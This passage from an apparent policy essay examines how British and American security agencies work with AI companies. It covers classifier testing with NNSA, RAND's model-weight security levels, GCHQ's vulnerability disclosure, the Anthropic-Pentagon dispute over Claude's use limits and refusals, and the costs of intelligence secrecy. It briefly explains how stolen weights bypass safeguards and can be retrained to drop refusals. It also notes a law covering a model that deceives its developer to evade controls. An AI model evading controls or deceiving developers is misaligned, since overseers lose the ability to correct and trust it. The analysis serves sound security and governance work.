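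Checking the classifier was awkward, because NNSA could not show Anthropic its secrets and Anthropic did not want to show the government its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

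| | NNSA | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied | Specialists, example prompts and the list of warning signs | The model, the artificial prompts and the classifier |
| Received | Access to the model and the classifier's results | The list and comments on the labels |
| Kept to itself | Classified facts about weapons | Users' conversations |

In this test the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and its overall accuracy was 96.2 per cent. Those figures imply that about 73 per cent of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts in all, only about 80 were harmless, and with a sample that small the real false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4 per cent. A rate that high would matter in real use, because almost everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear weapons is a student, an engineer or somebody following the news.

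The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real conversations. During a crisis in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing events. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the testers were using deliberately worrying prompts much like those in the original test.

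All these figures describe the classifier. Anthropic did not disclose what NNSA found when it tested Claude itself, so the public does not know whether the model ever gave a dangerous answer. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build similar classifiers with NNSA.

### What AISI has said about its security partners

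Britain has published much less about how its classified tests work. When the government gave AISI its present name, it said the institute would work with the national security community and build on the NCSC's expertise, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* also lists the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) as partners. Another partner is the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government launched in November 2024. It brings together universities, companies and government departments, including the Foreign Office.

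The links with GCHQ are personal as well as institutional. Adam Beaumont was GCHQ's Chief AI Officer before becoming AISI's interim director. Keast-Butler joined the institute's advisory board while running GCHQ.

In May 2024 AISI reported that several models had answered more than 600 expert-written questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. It kept the questions private and did not name the models. It did not say whether anyone with secret knowledge had helped write the questions, so the result is evidence of general scientific knowledge, not of weapons knowledge in particular.

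A classified British test could follow the American pattern. Cleared scientists from Dstl could write the questions and mark the answers, while AISI's engineers ran the model and tried to get round its refusals. The hardest decision would be what to tell the company. If the government says only that the model failed, the company's engineers may not know what to fix, but a full explanation could reveal the secret the test was meant to protect. NNSA found a workable compromise by giving Anthropic a list of warning signs without explaining how a weapon works.

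### Why stolen weights undo a company's safeguards

A company guards against misuse of its model by training it to refuse dangerous requests, running classifiers on conversations, and closing the accounts of people who misuse it. The classifiers and account controls run on the company's own servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy of the model weights. The thief can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, as with an open model, and the stolen model may be much more capable than any open one.

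The company cannot undo the theft with an update, and it may not know it has happened. The trade publication SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that a skilled intruder can copy the weights and leave without altering the original file. The thief can also study the copied weights for ways to get around the protections on the company's own version.

Frontier models are large files, so a company can slow their theft by limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte. A thief with a connection of one gigabit a second could copy them in about 2.2 hours. With a limit of one megabit a second, the same theft would take about 93 days, giving the company much longer to notice. The limit is easiest to apply to machines that do not serve customers, because those that do must constantly send out answers.

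### The RAND security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual scale for this kind of protection. It sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop, and describes the resources each kind of attacker might have.

| Level | Should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
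| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's report lists 38 distinct ways to steal weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They range from ordinary hacking to bribing an employee. RAND's main advice was to keep the weights on a few closely controlled systems, let fewer people reach them, watch for disloyal staff and hire outsiders to attempt a theft. The higher security levels need measures that would slow a company's work considerably, such as isolating the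 machines from the internet.

No leading company is known to have publicly claimed a particular RAND security level in 2026. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, the speaker could offer only a personal estimate because the facts are not public. The closest claim came in May 2025, when Anthropic said it had strengthened its security against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company, which include many of the attackers that MI5 and GCHQ exist to stop.

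Companies have some reason to keep quiet about their defences, since admitting a weakness invites attack. But a minister who is told only that a company takes security seriously cannot know whether its defences would stop ten criminals or a thousand government hackers. Companies could tell the government in confidence, and the NCSC has the skills to check what they say.

SL5 may still be some way off, since a first draft of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in 2026. The draft says the attackers have expertise years ahead of anything publicly known. A company would struggle to prepare for methods it has never heard of, so it would probably need help from government agencies that know of them.

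The methods that researchers use to improve models are also worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scale to these methods and identifies 44 ways to steal them. They are harder to lock away than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. An employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation, which no firewall would stop. That conversation could be worth a great deal to a rival if the methods let it do the same training with far fewer chips.

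### Spies, vetting and warnings

MI5 has long protected people from foreign recruiters. In October 2023 McCallum said that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online, often through professional networking sites. An AI engineer who receives a flattering offer of consultancy work may be unable to tell that the recruiter is a spy. MI5 might know, if it has seen the same false profile used on somebody else.

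The National Protective Security Authority, which is part of MI5, publishes advice with the NCSC for young technology companies on screening staff, checking investors and travelling abroad. The NCSC has also published guidelines, written with its American counterpart, on building AI systems securely. This advice is public and fairly general. Specific warnings to AI laboratories would be much more valuable, but neither body is known to have published how often it gives them.

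Demand for the intelligence services' help is likely to grow as AI laboratories expand in Britain, because MI5 will have more people to protect. Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, said that OpenAI had chosen Britain for its first permanent base outside the United States and that Anthropic was expanding its British operations to accommodate 800 employees.

Vetting would be of limited help to AI laboratories. The British government vets staff and contractors who handle its secrets, and the most thorough checks cover their finances, relationships and foreign contacts. Most employees of private AI companies never go through this vetting. Extending it to them would be slow, and a company that rejected everyone with relatives in China would lose good researchers and might break discrimination law.

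A check at the time of hiring also misses people who change sides later. Google hired the engineer Linwei Ding in 2019. Three years later he began copying confidential files about its AI chips and data centres to a personal account, while secretly working with Chinese technology firms. An American jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026. Google could have caught him earlier by monitoring its files more closely. An intelligence service might also have helped if it had learned that a Google employee was looking for investors in China.

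### Services that also want to use AI

The services are not neutral advisers, because they use AI and want to be better at it than their opponents. Rediff's summary of McCallum's October speech described the aim of their work with AISI as keeping a "capability edge" over people who seek to misuse the technology. In May 2026 Keast-Butler said AI could help spies translate languages and find "needles in haystacks", according to Broadband Breakfast's *UK Cyberspying Chief Calls AI 'an Unstoppable Force' and Warns About Russia* (2026). GCHQ is also developing a plan for a national cyber defence built on AI agents, though it is probably several years from completion.

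The government wants the AI companies to help build this defence. Jarvis told them that buying their ordinary products would not be enough to protect critical infrastructure, and asked them to develop new systems with the government. The same company could therefore work with GCHQ on a national project while AISI tests its models and MI5 protects its staff.

When the government renamed AISI, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the partnership with Dstl in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. It took the partnership as a sign that Britain was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that the models' weaknesses could endanger national security. Dstl's scientists are an obvious source of help with tests on chemical and biological weapons, so the partnership does not prove such a shift. But the same staff could learn from those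 tests how a model might be useful to the armed forces.

The conflict is sharpest when a service finds a flaw that it could exploit. Suppose GCHQ discovers a flaw in widely used software that lets an intruder read private files. If it tells the manufacturer, everyone who uses the software becomes safer, including terrorists and foreign officials. If it stays silent, it can spy on them, but criminals may also find the flaw and use it against British hospitals.

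### How GCHQ decides whether to disclose a flaw

GCHQ makes this choice through its Equities Process, which it first described publicly in November 2018. An "equity" is a vulnerability that GCHQ knows about. The fullest independent description of the process is in the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* from IPCO, the office that inspects how public bodies use surveillance powers.

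A panel of technical experts from the intelligence services considers the flaw first. If they cannot agree, the case goes to an Equity Board, which is usually chaired by someone from the NCSC and can include people from other departments. If the board disagrees, the case can go to a committee under the NCSC's chief executive. GCHQ presumes that disclosure is in the national interest, and it may keep a flaw secret only if there is "a clear and overriding national security benefit", as IPCO's *The Equities Process* puts it. The experts consider whether anyone could fix the flaw, how much intelligence it would provide and how much damage it could do if others found it. They review retained flaws at least once a year.

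GCHQ discloses many of the flaws it finds. Robert Hannigan, a former director, said Britain released more than 90 per cent of them but had to keep "some tools" for intelligence work, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). In 2018 Microsoft ranked the NCSC among the top five outside contributors to its programme for reporting flaws, Tech Monitor reported.

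The percentage is less reassuring than it looks, because it counts every flaw equally. A service would naturally keep the flaws most useful for spying, which are often the most dangerous in a criminal's hands. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted hospitals across England, used a flaw that the NSA had found and kept. According to Bailiwick Express, Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, said that Britain would "almost certainly" disclose a similar flaw, because an attack using it could spread from computer to computer by itself.

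Outsiders can rarely check such promises. After GCHQ reported one flaw to Microsoft, a writer for Lawfare noted that the agency might have reported the flaw as soon as it found it, used it until an opponent captured it, or caught somebody else using it. All three would reflect well on GCHQ, but they imply very different policies.

SecurityWeek criticised the process because only government agencies take part, GCHQ has no duty to publish reports, and flaws that allies share with Britain are exempt. The exemption is the most serious problem. If the NSA found a flaw in software that British hospitals use and shared it with GCHQ, the British process would not consider disclosing it.

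IPCO's inspectors found in 2019 that GCHQ made careful decisions about individual flaws, but they questioned whether it was assessing the combined risk of all the flaws it had kept. They also wanted better oversight by ministers. IPCO's own supervision of these decisions gained a legal basis in December 2022. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) states that the government gave it no extra money for the task and cut its budget by about 4 per cent for the following year.

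AI makes the inspectors' concern about combined risk more urgent. Jarvis said that in testing, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws by itself. If GCHQ found 100 flaws a year and kept 10 per cent, it would add 10 to its stock. If a model helped it find 5,000, the same share would add 500, and the technical panel would have 50 times as many decisions to make. A retained flaw is also less likely to stay secret when other countries and criminals can search the same software with similar models. Both points favour disclosing a larger share of flaws than before.

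It is also unclear whether the process covers flaws in AI models. If GCHQ found a sentence that made a Chinese chatbot reveal its users' conversations, it could treat it much like any other vulnerability. A trick that gets dangerous answers from an American model is different, because the company may have no complete fix and AISI would normally want the company to know. GCHQ has not said publicly what would happen if it wanted to keep such a trick secret and AISI wanted to report it.

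### Anthropic and the Department of War

In the United States, the government's wish to use AI led to an open fight with Anthropic. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its staff came to use Anthropic's Claude widely, including for classified work, according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). Anthropic wanted to forbid the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon demanded access for every lawful purpose. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the limit on surveillance directly concerned an intelligence service.

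Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported that the argument came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on Claude's use. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws.

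Anthropic challenged both decisions. In August a federal court in California ruled for the company. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and the judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September an appeal court in Washington upheld the other decision by two votes to one. The law in this case covers interference by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority held that the government did not need to show hostile intent, but the dissenting judge thought it did.

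The government's strongest point was about reliability. It showed that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a military operation. Elected governments also have a better claim than companies to decide how an army fights.

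But the department could have dealt with much of this by buying from another supplier. Excluding Anthropic from other companies' defence work went further. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company's agreement with the department prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If so, the dispute may have been more about who could enforce the limits than about the limits themselves.

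The case is ongoing. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeal court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed similar rulings before.

The dispute also threatened the nuclear testing, although NNSA had no part in the argument. After Trump's order, the Department of Energy began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic, and no public report shows what it decided about the tests. If a government uses its position as a customer to punish a company, the company may stop cooperating with the government's testers. Other developers may also conclude that it is risky to refuse a security agency anything. No similar dispute is publicly known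 in Britain, but AISI's testers also depend on companies' goodwill.

### The argument that defenders must know the tools

The services reply that they cannot defend the country against technology they do not use. By running frontier AI on government code, the NCSC learned things it could not have learned from a manual. AISI shares work with the NCSC on how defenders can use the newest models, and each helps the other understand what an attacker could do.

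Levy made a similar argument about software flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, he said that if the NCSC were separate from GCHQ, the intelligence services would still look for vulnerabilities, but the NCSC would be less likely to hear about them or influence what happened next. This is a good reason to involve defenders in these decisions, but the arrangement also means that the public depends on the NCSC to argue against colleagues in its own organisation, in meetings that nobody outside government can attend.

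The reply justifies using AI, and probably some secrecy about how it is used, but not keeping a particular flaw secret or pressing a company to drop a limit on surveillance. GCHQ could strengthen its case by publishing how many flaws it keeps secret each year and for how long, which would not identify any of them. Separating contract negotiators from model testers would let a company refuse a sale without putting the tests at risk.

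## What secrecy protects and what it costs

A conclusion is often less sensitive than the evidence for it, so officials could publish parts of many secret assessments of AI, just as GCHQ could publish a count of the software flaws it keeps secret. How much officials should publish depends on what they are trying to protect.

British officials classify information as official, secret or top secret, mainly according to how much damage a leak could do. Even people with a security clearance may read only the secret papers they need for their work. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, employees of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ commit a crime if they disclose, without permission, information about intelligence that they obtained through their jobs, even if the disclosure does no harm. They cannot argue in their defence that the disclosure served the public interest.

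### Sources, partners, dangerous knowledge and reputation

The strongest reason for secrecy is to protect sources and methods, the people and techniques that produce secret intelligence. The services normally refuse to confirm or deny that anyone is an agent. *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain, 2025) repeats the courts' usual explanation that if the government denies that one person is an agent, its silence about the next will look like an admission, and terrorists may kill that person.

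Suppose four people attend a meeting at a foreign AI laboratory where managers decide to steal an American company's model, and one of them is an MI6 agent. If Britain published the decision, the laboratory would have only four suspects, so MI6 would be right to share the finding with only a few ministers and officials. But a general judgement that foreign states are trying to steal models would not expose the agent, so his safety is no reason to withhold it.

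Secrecy also protects intelligence that other countries share. A service may not pass on a partner's intelligence without the partner's consent, a custom often called the control principle. British courts respect the custom but have not always followed it. In 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered the government to publish seven paragraphs about how American officials had treated Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. The information came from American intelligence, and ministers argued that publication would make American agencies share less. The judges took the argument seriously, but an American court had already published findings about Mohamed's treatment. Parliament later made it harder for courts to order this kind of disclosure.

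The control principle justifies withholding a partner's facts from anyone the partner has not approved, which may include other allies and the AI company concerned, but not withholding a judgement that Britain's own evidence supports. The principle could also skew which warnings people hear, since an American agency might be slow to approve a British warning that draws on its intelligence about an American company's model.

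Dangerous technical knowledge is different because a reader could use it to cause harm. If AISI finds that a model explains how to make a pathogen more contagious, it should not publish the explanation. The developer's safety staff still need enough detail to fix the model, and scientists with security clearance need to check whether the explanation is correct. Officials can usually tell everyone else that the problem exists and how serious it is.

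Protecting an institution's reputation is a bad reason to keep an assessment from anyone. Officials rarely give this reason, and may not realise that it motivates them. They can tell themselves that hiding a mistake protects sources, because agents will not trust a service that looks incompetent. This is partly true, but the same argument would justify hiding every mistake the service makes.

### What secrecy costs AI governance

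Outside scientists cannot check a claim if the evidence for it is secret. If MI5 announced that a model could help beginners make a biological weapon, a virologist would want to know whether the beginners had worked in a laboratory or the testers had only marked the model's written answers. These are very different kinds of evidence, and MI5 might not say which it had.

Secrecy can also keep reports from experts inside government. Lord Butler's inquiry into the Iraq intelligence found that officials used an important secret report in preparing a public document about Iraq's weapons, but did not show it to the specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff who could have judged its credibility. The UK government's response, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), quotes this finding. Butler concluded that officials should always look for a way to let the best available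 experts see reports on technical matters. A secret report about AI might similarly reach senior officials without reaching anyone who has trained a model.

Most company staff and regulators cannot read a classified report because they lack clearance, and many could not get it soon. Clearance for secret work normally requires about five years' residence in Britain, and clearance for top secret work about ten. Many AI researchers moved to Britain more recently than that.

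Foreign governments may suspect the motive behind a warning they cannot check. If the United States cited secret evidence that a free Chinese model was helping terrorists, Chinese officials might suspect it of trying to protect American companies that sell competing models. Even if the warning were true, they would have little reason to restrict the model without seeing the evidence.

The public has to trust the intelligence services, even though a frightening assessment can bring the services money and influence. People may trust them too much and support a bad policy, or trust them too little and ignore a real danger. Britain and the United States published secret intelligence before two recent wars, with very different results.

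### The Iraq dossier

On 24 September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. In his foreword Tony Blair, then prime minister, wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. According to the Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, however, the Joint Intelligence Committee had consistently told ministers in private that intelligence on most of Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear activity was limited and that many judgements were inferences.

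The best-known claim in the dossier was that Iraq could use some of these weapons within 45 minutes of an order. It came from a vague intelligence report that moving chemical or biological munitions into place took 20 minutes on average and 45 at most. Analysts thought this meant short-range battlefield weapons already near the units that would fire them. That timing would not have surprised any military expert. But the JIC left the analysts' interpretation out of its secret assessment of 9 September, and the dossier omitted it too.

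The government also published the claim in firmer wording, under "we judge", although specialists on the Defence Intelligence Staff wanted the dossier to say "intelligence suggests". Some newspapers then took the claim to be about missiles that could hit British bases in Cyprus. After the war MI6 came to doubt one of the people who had passed on the original report, and withdrew it.

Butler found that the JIC had written the assessment partly to help the armed forces plan, and this contributed to the problem. A commander about to invade should prepare for chemical weapons even if the evidence is weak, because soldiers without protective equipment could die. But readers of a public document will take the same precautionary judgement as a finding that the weapons exist. Published advice to plan for the worst from AI could mislead people in the same way.

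Butler called the loss of the JIC's warnings about its evidence "a serious weakness". Disarmament Diplomacy reported that he thought the dossier's judgements went to the outer limits of the intelligence but not beyond them. In a passage quoted by Salon (2004), he wrote that the JIC's name gave the government a "badge of objectivity". It also led readers to rely on the intelligence more than was justified.

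He suggested that future governments should write their own document, ask the JIC to check the intelligence in it, and publish it without the JIC's name. The UK government promised to keep its own argument separate from the JIC's assessment. It also said the JIC would normally present the most likely scenario and would clearly label any worst-case scenario.

### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

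In December 2021 American officials gave the *Washington Post* an unclassified intelligence document, with satellite photographs, about Russian forces near Ukraine. They said Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops as soon as early 2022. In January Britain's Foreign Office said Moscow was looking to install a friendly leader in Kyiv and named a former Ukrainian MP as a possible candidate. In February American officials said Russia was preparing a fake video of a Ukrainian attack as an excuse for war, and Britain published a map of possible invasion routes. Russia denied planning to attack, and invaded on 24 February.

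The warnings were right about the invasion, though some details, including the supposed choice of leader, remain unconfirmed. But American officials were badly wrong to expect Kyiv to fall within days.

The Ukraine warnings succeeded where the Iraq dossier failed mainly because the intelligence behind them was better. In 2002 MI6 had no agents with first-hand knowledge of Iraq's weapons programmes, so analysts had to infer a great deal. Careful wording would have made the dossier more honest, but Iraq still would not have had the weapons it described.

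The officials who published the Ukraine intelligence did not always provide evidence. When a reporter asked the State Department for proof of an alleged Russian plot to make a fake video, its spokesman offered only his own statement that the government had the information. The warning of an invasion was more credible because outsiders could check much of the wider story. Private companies sold satellite photographs of the troops, and Russians posted videos of tanks on trains. The central claim, that Russia would invade, was also definite enough that everyone would soon know whether it was true.

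But confirming that Russian troops had gathered near Ukraine did not show why they were there. French intelligence also saw the build-up. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, later said that his country's services had thought an invasion would be too damaging for Russia and that it had other options. Foreign AI programmes present a similar problem, because it is easier to see what a government can do than to know what it will decide.

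The two releases also had different purposes. Blair's government was making a case for confronting Iraq, by war if necessary, and caveats weakened that case. Before the invasion of Ukraine, London and Washington wanted to deter Russia, prepare sanctions and undermine any Russian pretext for war. These aims also gave them reasons to exaggerate, but a false prediction would have embarrassed them within weeks.

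### A warning that a model is about to enable an attack

Suppose an informant tells MI5 that a small group is using an open AI model to plan the release of a dangerous microbe. AISI tests the model and finds that it gives correct advice on a step where earlier models failed. AITAC judges that the group is likely to attempt an attack within six months, and ministers have to decide what to publish.

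AITAC would be making two claims. The one about the group depends on an informant whom nobody outside MI5 can question, while the one about the model depends on a test that other scientists could repeat. If ministers merged them into a statement that AI was about to cause a biological attack, strong evidence for one could hide weak evidence for the other, as happened when officials combined separate points in the Iraq dossier.

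Publishing the details could also do harm that the Ukraine disclosures did not. Russia already knew where its tanks were, and learned from the photographs mostly that others knew too. If ministers named an open model, every other would-be attacker would learn which one to download. Publishing the test would be worse, because the answers that prove the model is dangerous are also instructions for an attack. Ministers would have to rely on a few trusted laboratories, preferably including some abroad, to repeat the test in private. They could then tell the public which laboratories had done so and whether the results agreed.

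| Recipient | What they need | What officials can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | The judgement, the confidence behind it and any disagreement | Usually the informant's name |
| The model's developer | The questions and answers that worry the testers | How MI5 learned of the group |
| Allied testers | Enough of the method to repeat the test | The group's identity |
| Hospitals and suppliers | Symptoms or suspicious orders to watch for | The model's answers |
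| The public | How likely an attack is, who judged it and what to do | The model's name, while it would help attackers |

If the model ran only on its developer's servers, the company could fix the problem first and the government could name the model afterwards. But no one can recall an open model once people have copied it, so waiting to name it would add little safety, though it might still give the police time to arrest the group.

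Ministers would also need to say whether an attack was the most likely outcome or the worst one AITAC considered plausible. Even a careful warning might look foolish later if the police stopped the attack, because the public would see only that nothing had happened. The government could reduce this problem by promising to release more evidence after any trial. Evidence released under a promise made before anyone knew the outcome would be more convincing than evidence ministers released only when it made them look good.

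### Rewriting, clearing and publishing together

Officials can rewrite a secret report at a lower classification. American agencies often put a shorter version beneath a line in the document, so that the recipient can cut off the secret part and pass on the rest. This works well when the reader needs an instruction more than an explanation. For example, a hospital can install a security update without knowing which intercepted message revealed the flaw.

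The main danger is that removing secrets from an assessment can also remove its caveats. Since Butler's review, the front page of a JIC assessment has carried a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence behind it. AITAC could publish a version of that box with each public judgement. It could state that a judgement about a group's plans is unconfirmed and rests on one source, without naming the informant.

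Turning a secret report into a public one doesn't have to take long. On 6 July 2026 Britain's surveillance watchdog, IPCO, sent the secret version of a report on MI5 to the Prime Minister and the courts, and two days later it gave the government an open version, according to its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). It published the open version on 16 July. An independent investigator wrote the report, so he had less reason than a minister to leave out awkward facts.

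Another remedy is to give outside experts security clearance to read the evidence. The nearest British model is the special advocate, a cleared lawyer who represents someone in a hearing that person is barred from attending. The lawyer sees the secret evidence but normally cannot discuss it with that person. Carr and colleagues wrote that special advocates reduce the unfairness of such hearings but do not remove it.

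A scientist who reviewed AITAC's evidence would face similar limits. She could tell the public that she found the assessment reasonable but not explain why, so people would have to trust her as well as MI5. If she disagreed, she might be unable to publish the fact that supported her view. AITAC could also choose reviewers who were likely to approve. A scientific academy could guard against this by choosing the reviewers itself, and AITAC could agree beforehand to publish whether they dissented.

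Allied agencies can also publish guidance together. In October 2024 the Five Eyes issued shared advice to help new technology companies protect themselves, especially from foreign states, according to MI5's *News and Speeches*. Joint guidance means a company doesn't have to reconcile five sets of advice, and it shows that several governments are willing to endorse the same concern publicly. But every agency has to approve the text, so it tends to be general and slow to appear. As with AITAC's agreed papers, the signatories may also all be relying on the same report.

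These remedies could let a service become more open in order to stay secret, as Moore put it. They work best when the government holds the evidence and has to decide who may see it, but with AI, the government may not have the evidence.

### What companies must tell governments

AI companies keep secrets for some of the same reasons intelligence services do. They want to protect their methods and their users' privacy, keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, and perhaps protect their reputations. But a government that doesn't know about an incident cannot know which company records to request.

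California has one of the most specific reporting laws. Since January 2026, developers of frontier models have had to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company might therefore have no duty under this law to report that Chinese spies had stolen its best model. It is also unclear whether the law would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

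In the European Union, developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing a threshold of training computation. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Britain is outside the EU, so these reports do not automatically reach AISI or MI5.

Britain appears to have no equivalent law for frontier AI, and older laws cover only some cases. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, anyone with information they believe might help prevent a terrorist attack must tell the police as soon as reasonably practicable, unless they have a reasonable excuse. An employee in Britain who read a user's plan for an attack could therefore commit a crime by keeping quiet. But an employee who found that a model could help terrorists, and knew of no particular attack, would probably have no such duty. Data protection law requires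 organisations to report serious breaches of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours, but this duty would not apply if a model broke into a server and took only software.

British law is therefore better suited to threats than to hazards. A duty to report any serious unauthorised intrusion by an AI system, and any theft of frontier model weights, would fill much of the gap. The law would also have to name someone to receive reports at any hour, to avoid a delay like the one in the Medicare case. A very broad duty might do less good, because companies worried about fines would report every odd answer and officials could miss the reports that mattered.

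### Who checks the services

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses, who can read secret material and question the heads of the services. It looks at operations mainly after they have finished. Ministers can withhold some information from it, and the Prime Minister can remove passages from its reports if publishing them would damage the services' work. It can still be useful on the kind of question that AI raises. The UK government's *Iraqi weapons of mass destruction* summarises the committee's 2003 inquiry into whether the Iraq intelligence was adequate and whether ministers had represented it accurately in public. The committee criticised the lack of context for the 45-minute claim a year before Butler did.

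The committee can oversee AITAC because it is part of MI5. AISI belongs to the technology department, which was not on the list of bodies for oversight that the government and the committee agreed in 2013, and the government does not appear to have added it since. The Commons committee that covers that department can question AISI, but its members do not routinely see secret intelligence. If AISI's test results and AITAC's conclusion did not match, perhaps neither committee could examine both.

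Senior judges called judicial commissioners check the services' use of their most intrusive powers. For example, a minister normally needs a commissioner's approval before letting GCHQ intercept someone's messages. The commissioners' office, IPCO, also inspects how the services have used their powers. If GCHQ hacked a foreign AI laboratory, a commissioner could ask whether the hacking was necessary and proportionate, but it would not be the commissioner's job to decide whether AITAC's assessment of the laboratory was right.

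The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints from people who think the services have treated them unlawfully. Rebel News' *Tribunal tells Home Office it can no longer hide its secret* reports that in November 2026 the tribunal stopped the Home Office from refusing to confirm a secret order to Apple, which is widely thought to concern access to encrypted data. The judges reportedly inferred that ministers or officials had already authorised briefings to newspapers about the order. Rebel News is a partisan source and relied partly on another site's report of the judgment. If this account is accurate, the government was telling judges that confirming the order would be too dangerous after ministers or officials had already had it confirmed to journalists.

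### MI5's false evidence

In 2020 the BBC journalist Daniel De Simone was investigating a violent right-wing extremist, known in court as X, who was also an MI5 agent. X had abused two women and, to terrorise one of them, known as Beth, had told her that he worked for MI5. MI5's head of communications confirmed to De Simone that X was an agent, without proper authorisation and despite MI5's policy of neither confirming nor denying such claims.

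In 2022 the government asked the High Court to stop the BBC from naming X. A senior MI5 officer told the court in a written statement that MI5 had kept to its policy. The special advocates asked for notes of the conversations with De Simone, but MI5 stood by its account. It repeated this false account to the tribunal where Beth was suing it, and to the High Court again when she challenged one of the tribunal's decisions. It also misled IPCO. The account was exposed as false only because De Simone had kept notes and a recording.

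After MI5 apologised, it continued to give the court misleading evidence about what had happened, according to the BBC's *How MI5 piled falsehood on falsehood in the case of neo-Nazi spy*. Two investigations commissioned by MI5 blamed mistakes and found no deliberate attempt to mislead. In July 2025 Carr and colleagues ruled that both investigations had serious procedural deficiencies, and called for a new one under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office.

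IBTimes UK's *Why Is MI5 Being Accused of Lying to the Courts?* reports that the investigation, by the retired judge Sir John Goldring, found a "cascade of dishonesty" in which one officer had repeatedly lied. MI5 had told MI6 and a foreign partner the truth. The judges could also have heard it safely in a closed hearing, which Parliament had designed for such evidence. Protecting X therefore cannot explain why MI5 misled them. Officers were either hiding a breach of MI5's own rules or too ready to believe colleagues who said there had been none.

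In October 2025 McCallum said the courts had "justly criticised" MI5 and that he valued independent oversight (BBC, *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief*). By September 2026 MI5 had accepted Goldring's findings "without reservation" (JNS, *Britain’s MI5 security agency admits officers gave false evidence*). It has begun making changes, which IPCO will inspect. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised to strengthen her oversight of MI5 (LBC, *MI5 under scrutiny after report finds 'serious failings'*).

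No one has faced contempt proceedings. On 3 November 2026 the High Court decided that proceedings against MI5 or any of its officers would not be in the public interest, according to The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026). The court left open the possibility of the police passing evidence of other crimes to prosecutors.

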